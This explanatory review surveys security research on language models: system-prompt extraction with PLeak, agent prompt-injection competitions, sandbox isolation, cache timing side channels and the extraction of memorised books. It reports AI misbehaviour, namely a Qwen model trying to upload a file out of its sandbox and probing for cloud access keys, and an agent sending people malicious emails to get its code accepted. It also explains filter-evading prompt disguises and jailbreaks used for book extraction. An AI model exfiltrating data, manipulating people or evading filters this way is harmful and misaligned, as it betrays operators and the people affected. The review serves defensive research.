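Across 25 local combinations of five models and five prompt collections, the attack recovered the exact system prompt in 82.3% of cases on average. The lowest rate was 32.7%, on Llama 2. Seemingly minor choices in the test set-up had large effects. On one Llama 2 set-up, the rate rose from 40.1% with two practice prompts to 72.8% with eight. In another test on Llama 2, the rate was 97.1% when the application searched for the most likely reply and 55.7% when it sampled tokens at random, as chat services usually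 do.

Hui and colleagues then sent queries developed on Llama 2 to 50 live applications on Poe. They compared PLeak with two sets of handwritten queries from earlier papers and with two jailbreak methods they had adapted to steal prompts, GCG and AutoDAN. The table compares the live results with those for the closest local set-up, Llama 2 with system prompts that give the model a role to play. "Exact" means the attack recovered the prompt and nothing else. "Contained" means the whole prompt appeared somewhere in the recovered text.

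| Attack | Exact, local | Exact, live | Contained, local | Contained, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten queries, set 1 | 14.6% | 2% | 14.6% | 16% |
| Handwritten queries, set 2 | 0.4% | 20% | 48.0% | 24% |
| Adapted GCG | 26.8% | 8% | 86.7% | 10% |
| Adapted AutoDAN | 59.8% | 18% | 85.8% | 26% |
| PLeak | 72.8% | 68% | 99.2% | 72% |

PLeak's exact rate barely fell on live applications, and the 95% confidence interval for the live figure runs from about 54% to 79%. The other rows suggest that local stand-ins are a much poorer guide to live applications than PLeak's result alone would indicate. By the looser rule, GCG and AutoDAN each recovered more than 85% of prompts locally, but only 10% and 26%, respectively, on Poe. For the second set of handwritten queries, whether the rate rose or fell depends on the rule.

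Part of the explanation is a step that PLeak added for the live test. It asked for the system prompt in a slightly altered form that the attacker could change back, so that a filter looking for the original wording would miss it. According to Hui and colleagues, this raised the "contained" rate by around 50 points. Without it, PLeak would have recovered at most about 22% of the prompts on Poe, roughly as many as the better rival attacks. Much of its lead there may therefore come from this alteration, and the gradient search may contribute less than the local results suggest.

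The simulated applications had no filter, so tests on them couldn't have shown that a disguise would matter so much. Hui and colleagues didn't know whether the Poe applications had deliberate defences. Those applications also ran on different models, including ChatGPT and PaLM 2. The attack can still work after a change of model alone, since queries developed on Llama 2 recovered over 90% of prompts from three other open-weight models, but all three were weaker than the commercial ones.

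PLeak also sent several queries to each application and kept the text that the replies had in common. With only one query, it recovered the exact system prompt from 42% of the Poe applications. An operator who limited suspicious queries might therefore have reduced the leak considerably.

The choice of live targets may have favoured the attacks. A researcher needs the true prompt to score a recovery as exact, so the 50 applications presumably had public prompts. Developers who keep their prompts secret may also tell the model not to reveal them.

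Poe had not replied to the researchers' report when they published. The figures describe its applications in 2024, and the models behind them have since changed, but prompt leakage remains a problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) notes that the security organisation OWASP included system prompt leakage in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for such applications. It also describes a flaw in the coding agent Windsurf, where an attacker who knew the leaked instructions could misuse a poorly protected tool to steal configuration files. A leaked prompt can therefore help an attacker choose which tools to target.

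### Public competitions against commercial agents

Large public competitions test a commercial model inside an application that the organisers invent. This removes the doubt about whether a Llama or Mistral checkpoint is a fair substitute for it, but doubts about mock tools and planted data remain.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran its Agent Red Teaming Challenge from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 22 models, some not yet released, from eight developers, including Meta and Mistral. Participants attacked anonymous agents with simulated tools, so they couldn't choose targets by reputation. They could write to an agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read. Anthropic's Claude models resisted the attacks best. Anthropic was one of the sponsors, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute.

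*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of a later competition that concentrated on hidden instructions. In 41 scenarios involving tool calls, coding and computer use, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are not directly comparable with the much higher 85% to 100% that Fu and colleagues measured on Le Chat. The competition's total includes every draft that failed while a participant was still working out an attack. Fu and colleagues used hours of computation to develop each attack, kept the best prompt and then counted how often it worked. A fair comparison would run each of the competition's best attacks in many fresh conversations.

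The rates say more about how much effort an attacker needs. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the number needed for an even chance of at least one success would be:

n = log 0.5 ÷ log(1 − p)

If attempts are independent and each has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker needs about 8 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 0.5%, the attacker needs about 138, which would take a person a long afternoon and a program a few minutes. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and some participants are much better than others. An expert might need far fewer tries, and a novice might never succeed.

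Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. That is better evidence of a shared weakness than a single prompt that happens to work twice, because the scenarios had different tools and goals. But the scenarios all came from one organiser's environment, so they may share features that real applications lack.

Gray Swan published the environment with 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen but had not transferred to any closed model. These attacks show that a flaw in Qwen needn't exist in commercial agents. They can't be used to estimate how often attacks on Qwen transfer, because Gray Swan selected only attacks that hadn't, presumably to avoid releasing working attacks on commercial products. Estimating that rate would require knowing how many Qwen attacks did transfer.

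The competition has since become a regular event, with rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and at least five more by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan contest, with large prizes, for hidden-instruction attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions. Earlier rounds had to simulate this software. Reflection calls the contest the largest and most realistic test of its kind. If attacks that beat a model in the simulated rounds fail against the same model in its production harness, the difference would show how much protection the harness adds.

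### A Qwen model and the closed test environment

Mock tools that return prepared text can't harm anyone outside the laboratory. Many agent tests need something more realistic, such as a command line where the model can run real programs. Researchers put the command line inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what those programs can reach.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that a Qwen3.8 model had tried to upload a file from a sandbox to a storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Nobody was attacking the model at the time.

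*Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes an incident that occurred while Cohere was running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark of security analysts' work. The model was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, and tried to send a test string to a storage area on Alibaba's cloud. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection. Cohere wrote that on a developer's laptop with ordinary internet access, the request would have reached the server before anyone noticed.

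This behaviour appeared in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. In a study of 1,000 calls, the chance of it appearing would have been at most about 1%. An operator whose agents make 10 million calls a week could see up to 100 cases a week.

Cohere then looked for the trigger by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model turned to an internal address where cloud servers collect temporary access keys. Because Cohere had supplied the start of the command, those percentages don't measure how often Qwen looks for keys in ordinary tasks. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model towards the behaviour.

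The evidence for deliberate spying is weak. Cohere couldn't tell whether the upload was intentional or left over from training. Сизов's *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (2026) reports that outside researchers favoured the second explanation. If Alibaba trained the model in practice environments that routinely saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned the behaviour there. A test string would also be an odd thing to steal. Cohere has a commercial interest in the story because it sells competing models, and Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) identifies it as a rival. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, when the model had more than three million downloads on Hugging Face.

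Local tests need isolation because, although downloaded weights can't send anything by themselves, an agent with a command line and a network connection can, whether because of a planted instruction, a habit from training or a mistake. Security researchers have more reason to worry than most, because they deliberately try to make agents misbehave. If they test an attack that makes the agent send a file to a stranger, and the sandbox allows outside connections, a successful test will actually leak the file.

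In tests quoted by Willison, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access. One agent, trying to solve its task, sent people targeted emails with malicious content to get them to accept its changes to some code. It also planned a prompt injection against other coding agents.

A researcher can cut an agent's network connection and still learn what it would have done by recording the destination and contents of every call it attempts. The success criterion then has to count attempts, since no upload can finish. Fake access keys are safer than real ones even in an isolated sandbox, because the isolation may be imperfect.

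An isolated agent that finds no working connection may work out that it is in a test, and AISI, the British institute, warns that an agent may change its behaviour if it knows it is being evaluated. In an experiment on how much an agent could learn about its surroundings, the institute put the open-source coding agent OpenClaw in a sandbox and initially blocked all outside access except through the institute's internal relays. Researchers can make a sealed environment more convincing by using similar relays with imitation websites and mail servers that respond like real ones, but they then have to invent more of the application themselves.

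## Local and live tests of data leakage

An agent leaks data when software carries out an action that its model requested. A service with no tools can also leak data, because the speed of its answers can show that somebody else recently sent the same text, and its model can reproduce passages from its training data. Researchers have looked for both leaks in open-weight models run on their own machines and in commercial services.

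### Why a repeated opening gets a faster answer

A model processes the whole prompt before it produces the first token of an answer. For each prompt token, it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again for every later token. In the models behind today's chat services, these numbers depend only on the token and the tokens before it, so two prompts that share their first 2,000 tokens have the same keys and values for those tokens. Server programs such as vLLM and SGLang can keep the keys and values from one request and reuse them for another that starts with the same tokens, which is called prompt caching.

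The wait for the first token is roughly:

time to first token ≈ network delay + time in the queue + new tokens ÷ tokens processed per second

Suppose a server processes 10,000 prompt tokens per second. A new prompt of 5,000 tokens takes 500 milliseconds. If the server already holds the first 4,750 tokens, it only has to process the other 250, which takes 25 milliseconds. A customer can easily notice that difference. Reusing just 16 tokens would save less than 2 milliseconds, which ordinary network delays can hide.

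If customers share a cache, a fast answer to a text that one customer has never sent suggests that another customer has sent it. For instance, someone with a leaked draft contract could check whether any customer had recently given it to the model. They wouldn't learn which customer, and the evidence disappears when the server deletes the stored numbers. The match has to start at the first token, so a different opening word prevents reuse.

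### Attacks on a shared local server

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, ran Llama-2-13B on a single graphics card and simulated several users sharing it. The server software, SGLang, could give priority to waiting requests with the longest opening already in its cache. The attacker could then tell which guess matched another user's prompt from the order of the answers, without measuring response times. The attacker guessed one token at a time, and fully or partly recovered the user's own text in 99% of cases when the surrounding template was known. The success rate was 95% without any background knowledge.

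*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used response times to recover hidden system prompts. Its classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether a server had stored one more token of a prompt. The attack needed an average of 111 queries per token, and 89% of the recovered text was correct.

These local attacks avoided several difficulties of a live service. The connection was stable, and the attacker could clear the cache between guesses. Each guess also enters the cache, so if the attacker doesn't clear it, a repeated guess may get a fast answer only because the attacker sent it before.

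### The 2024 audit of 17 providers

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial providers shared caches between customers. They used their own accounts as both victim and attacker and sent prompts of 5,000 random letters, so no real customer's text was involved. They measured 250 response times for prompts that began with text another account had just sent, and 250 for entirely new prompts.

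To compare the two sets, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

D = maxₜ [F_repeated(t) − F_new(t)]

F(t) is the share of answers that arrived within t seconds. If 60% of the answers to repeated openings arrived within 0.4 seconds, but only 20% of the answers to new prompts did, D is at least 0.4. With n response times in each set, the chance of a gap this large without any caching is approximately:

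p ≈ exp(−nD²)

Gu and colleagues required p to be below one in 100 million. With 250 timings in each set, D must be at least about 0.27. This threshold makes a false accusation very unlikely, but the test can miss a cache that only occasionally produces a fast answer.

In September and early October 2024, the audit found caching at eight of the 17 providers, and caches shared between unrelated customers at seven. At OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the affected model was an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation said.

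Nine of the providers served Llama models with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Cache shared between customers | No caching detected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity | Hyperbolic, OctoAI, Together |
| Llama 3 8B | Replicate | Groq |

The hosts advertised the same models, so the leak evidently depended on how each host ran them. On Fireworks, the size of a Llama model had no clear effect on how easily Gu and colleagues could detect caching. One of the researchers was a co-founder of Together, as in the summer 2024 audit of Llama hosts.

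In October 2024 the researchers reported their results to every provider where they had found caching and gave them at least 60 days to make fixes. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

The researchers could not find a practical way to use this leak to recover other people's prompts. In early experiments, they could not reliably detect one additional stored token, which Song and colleagues had done with 99% accuracy on a local server. They did not rule out such attacks and thought prompts built from a known template might be easier to recover.

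### Network noise, routing and load

In the audit, detection worked well on three hosts when prompts had at least about 1,000 tokens, but fell to chance as prompts became very short. A local demonstration with a short prompt may therefore be weak evidence of what an attacker could detect over the internet.

Large services also spread requests over many servers, which may each have their own cache. If a service chooses among S servers at random and the victim sends the same prompt v times, the chance that an attacker reaches a server that has stored it is:

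P = 1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵛ

If requests are routed at random among 20 servers, the chance of reaching a particular server is 5% after one request and 72% after 25. Such routing may explain why Gu and colleagues had to send each prompt 25 times to detect cache sharing in the OpenAI and Azure embedding services. A local experiment on one server doesn't test the effect of routing.

By late 2025 several providers had changed their rules. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the audit on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly. But sharing reappeared when customers went through OpenRouter, which passed on their requests under its own credentials, so they all looked like one organisation to the provider. The table shows the results for two OpenRouter accounts. Some providers also report how many prompt tokens came from the cache, which gives a second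 way to detect sharing.

| Provider | Average time, new prompt | Average time, opening sent by another account | p from timing | Requests with reported reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | 0.396 s | 0.365 s | 0.0017 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 0.428 s | 0.386 s | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Not reported |
| OpenAI | 0.574 s | 0.858 s | 0.61 | 4.8% |

Timing alone would have revealed the sharing only at Fireworks. At OpenAI, 4.8% of requests reused an opening, so even if all of them had been faster, they could have raised D by only about 0.05, far below the 0.27 that the test requires. In a test of Groq with one account and direct access, answers to prompts with a reused opening took longer on average than answers to new prompts. A timing audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a provider keeps customers' caches separate.

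Fahey found no sharing between accounts when customers gave OpenRouter their own provider credentials. With shared credentials, the problem was still present in summer 2026. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) covered 28 popular closed models on OpenRouter and found cache sharing between accounts on at least one route for 12 of them. It found none for one model, had inconclusive results for 11, and did not test the other four.

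Sun and colleagues also recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted through another account on a live route. They got further than Gu and colleagues, but they used reported token counts instead of timing and knew that each word was one of four, which left 65,536 possible sequences. An attacker trying to recover an ordinary prompt may face tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position.

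Load from other customers can also weaken the timing signal. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) tested a vLLM server that already had real users and ran a version of Llama 8B further trained by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In ordinary traffic, the cached prompt was answered faster in 79.0% of paired tests, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Adding two programs that kept sending requests reduced this to 63.3%, and increasing their number to eight caused no further detectable drop.

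At these rates, an attacker who took a majority vote over nine independent comparisons would be right about 98% of the time in ordinary traffic and 80% under the added load. Nine independent comparisons may be hard to get, however, because the attacker's own requests fill the cache.

Other measurements seem much less affected by load. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, examined how a reused opening affects other requests waiting in the server's queue. They replayed recorded production traffic on a local vLLM server at up to half its capacity. A single test could show whether another user had sent a given text of 256 tokens or more, with a true-positive rate at least 98 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The attack still worked when only the answer that used the cache was delayed, a defence several earlier papers had proposed.

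A busy server is therefore poor protection. Keeping customers' caches separate is much better, and Sun and Xiao write that commercial services now limit each cache to one organisation, workspace or account. This limit doesn't protect customers of an intermediary that puts them all behind one account.

### Measuring memorised text with probabilities

A prompt cache holds text that customers sent minutes or hours ago, while memorised training text can be years old and is stored in the model's weights wherever the model runs. The usual test for memorisation is to give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and check whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly.

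With the weights, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of those 50 tokens instead of waiting for the model to produce them. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a user would see it about once in 200 tries. Even that rate is high, because there are so many ways to continue a passage that a model would almost never produce 50 particular tokens by chance.

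In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. They checked the threshold on books published after Llama 3.1's training ended. In one of those novels, every passage except the copyright notice and popular quotations had a probability below a trillionth of the threshold. The threshold is therefore cautious, and the measurements probably miss some memorised text.

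### Two hundred books in fourteen open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used to train Llama. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability of each passage's continuation. The result for a whole book is its coverage:

coverage = characters inside at least one extracted continuation ÷ characters in the book

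The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter novel and for Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Kadrey has sued Meta over its use of books. Pythia's public training data also includes Books3.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
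| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost all of one book and almost none of another, although both were in its training data. Only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 could be extracted from the model. Such an average can be low even when the model has memorised a book from beginning to end. Most models had not memorised most of the books.

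Coverage also differed between model families. At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B but only 6% for Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba hasn't disclosed whether it used Books3, so the gap doesn't show that it trained Qwen more carefully. Qwen may have learned its few passages from quotations on websites. The researchers didn't test any Mistral models.

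Coverage also depends on how much of the book the researcher supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, giving Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of context instead of 50 raised coverage from about 12.5% to nearly 80%. Low coverage with short openings therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised a book.

In a separate experiment, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of Harry Potter and got back a nearly exact copy of the whole novel, rather than scattered passages of 50 tokens. The copy scored 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match. Their generation method compares the probabilities of several possible continuations, so it always gives the same result.

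### Extracting books from commercial models

Cooper and colleagues tested only base models, whereas commercial assistants may refuse to recite a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial assistants in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They ran the tests between mid-August and mid-September 2025, mostly with books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised.

They gave each assistant a short opening, had it continue repeatedly, and compared the output with the real book. Since they had no probabilities, they counted only long stretches of nearly exact text, each at least 100 words long and in the right order:

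near-verbatim recall = words in matching stretches ÷ words in the book

The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Jailbreak used | Recall | Longest matching stretch | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

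Claude also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Harry Potter was an extreme case, though, and most experiments with copyrighted books recovered no more than 10% of the text. As a check, the researchers tested all four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after the models had finished training, and none could continue even its opening.

Ahmed and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the providers. They adjusted the settings separately for each service to get as much text as possible, and each figure comes from a single run, so Claude's high score doesn't show that it memorised more than the others. GPT-4.1 may have memorised more than its low score suggests, because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter.

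The researchers recovered more text from GPT-4.1 when they started again at each chapter and retried after refusals. The same request could fail and later succeed, so the original 4% partly reflects when the assistant happened to refuse.

Filters can hide memorised text in a similar way. In early tests, Gemini sometimes returned an empty answer with a link to documentation about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted work. The researchers later got long passages of the same book from it, so the empty answers did not show what the model had memorised.

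The result for *A Game of Thrones* is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 wrote scenes with the right characters and events, but no passage was close enough to the book's text to count as a match. The model may not have memorised the text, or its training may have made it less likely to reproduce the text exactly. Token probabilities for the real text could have provided evidence on which explanation is right, but customers couldn't get them.

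### What researchers lose without probabilities

A researcher who has the weights can calculate a model's chance of reproducing a passage in one pass through the model. If a service returns only text, showing with 95% confidence that this chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, none of which reproduces the passage. *The Great Gatsby* alone has roughly 27,000 overlapping passages in the local method, so covering it this way would take about 81 million requests. Even then, the result would depend on how readily the assistant recites text as well as on what it has memorized.

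Without probabilities, researchers also cannot map in detail where memorised passages lie. An assistant whose output diverges from the text in chapter two may never return to it, even if it has memorised chapter ten. Near-verbatim recall therefore gives only a lower bound on memorisation, and often a loose one.

Fine-tuning can also reveal memorised text that a model refuses to output. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that it can make models recall copyrighted books word for word. The paper also describes earlier work in which Nasr and others fine-tuned production models until they continued text like base models, then extracted short memorised passages. If some extra training can make a model reproduce a book it previously refused to output, the text was still in the weights when it refused.

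Famous books are probably much easier to extract than private data. Websites often quote Harry Potter, while a private email may appear in the training data only once. A model can memorize little of even a published novel, as with *Sandman Slim*. Neither book study measured how often models reveal personal information, so their percentages can't be used to estimate that risk.

### What the local model represents

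The results of a timing test depend on the serving program, the cache rules and the traffic more than on the local model. If a company replaced Llama with Qwen on the same server and customers still shared a cache, it could expect the same kind of leak. Moving an unchanged Llama model to another host could remove the leak, as the differences between hosts in the 2024 audit suggest.

Memorisation depends mostly on the weights and their training data. Llama 3.1 70B retains the Harry Potter text it memorised whichever host runs it, although a filter may keep customers from seeing that text. Two models on the same machine can differ greatly in what they have memorised, as Llama and Qwen did with *The Alchemist*. A company that rents Llama can therefore use published tests of the same checkpoint to judge what the model has memorised, but needs a separate test of its host's cache.

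For a company that uses Claude, Llama results can at most suggest which books to try. Ahmed and colleagues used them this way and found that Claude had also memorised Harry Potter and *1984*. But because they mostly chose books that Llama had memorised, their study can't show how many books Claude had memorised that Llama had not.

A provider can protect all its customers at once by separating their caches, as OpenAI did for its embedding service. Removing memorised text is much harder. A filter can block it in a hosted service, but Meta can't alter the copies of Llama 3.1 70B that people have already downloaded. Filters don't always work, either. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December 2025, Ahmed and colleagues could still extract text from some of the hosted services they had tested.
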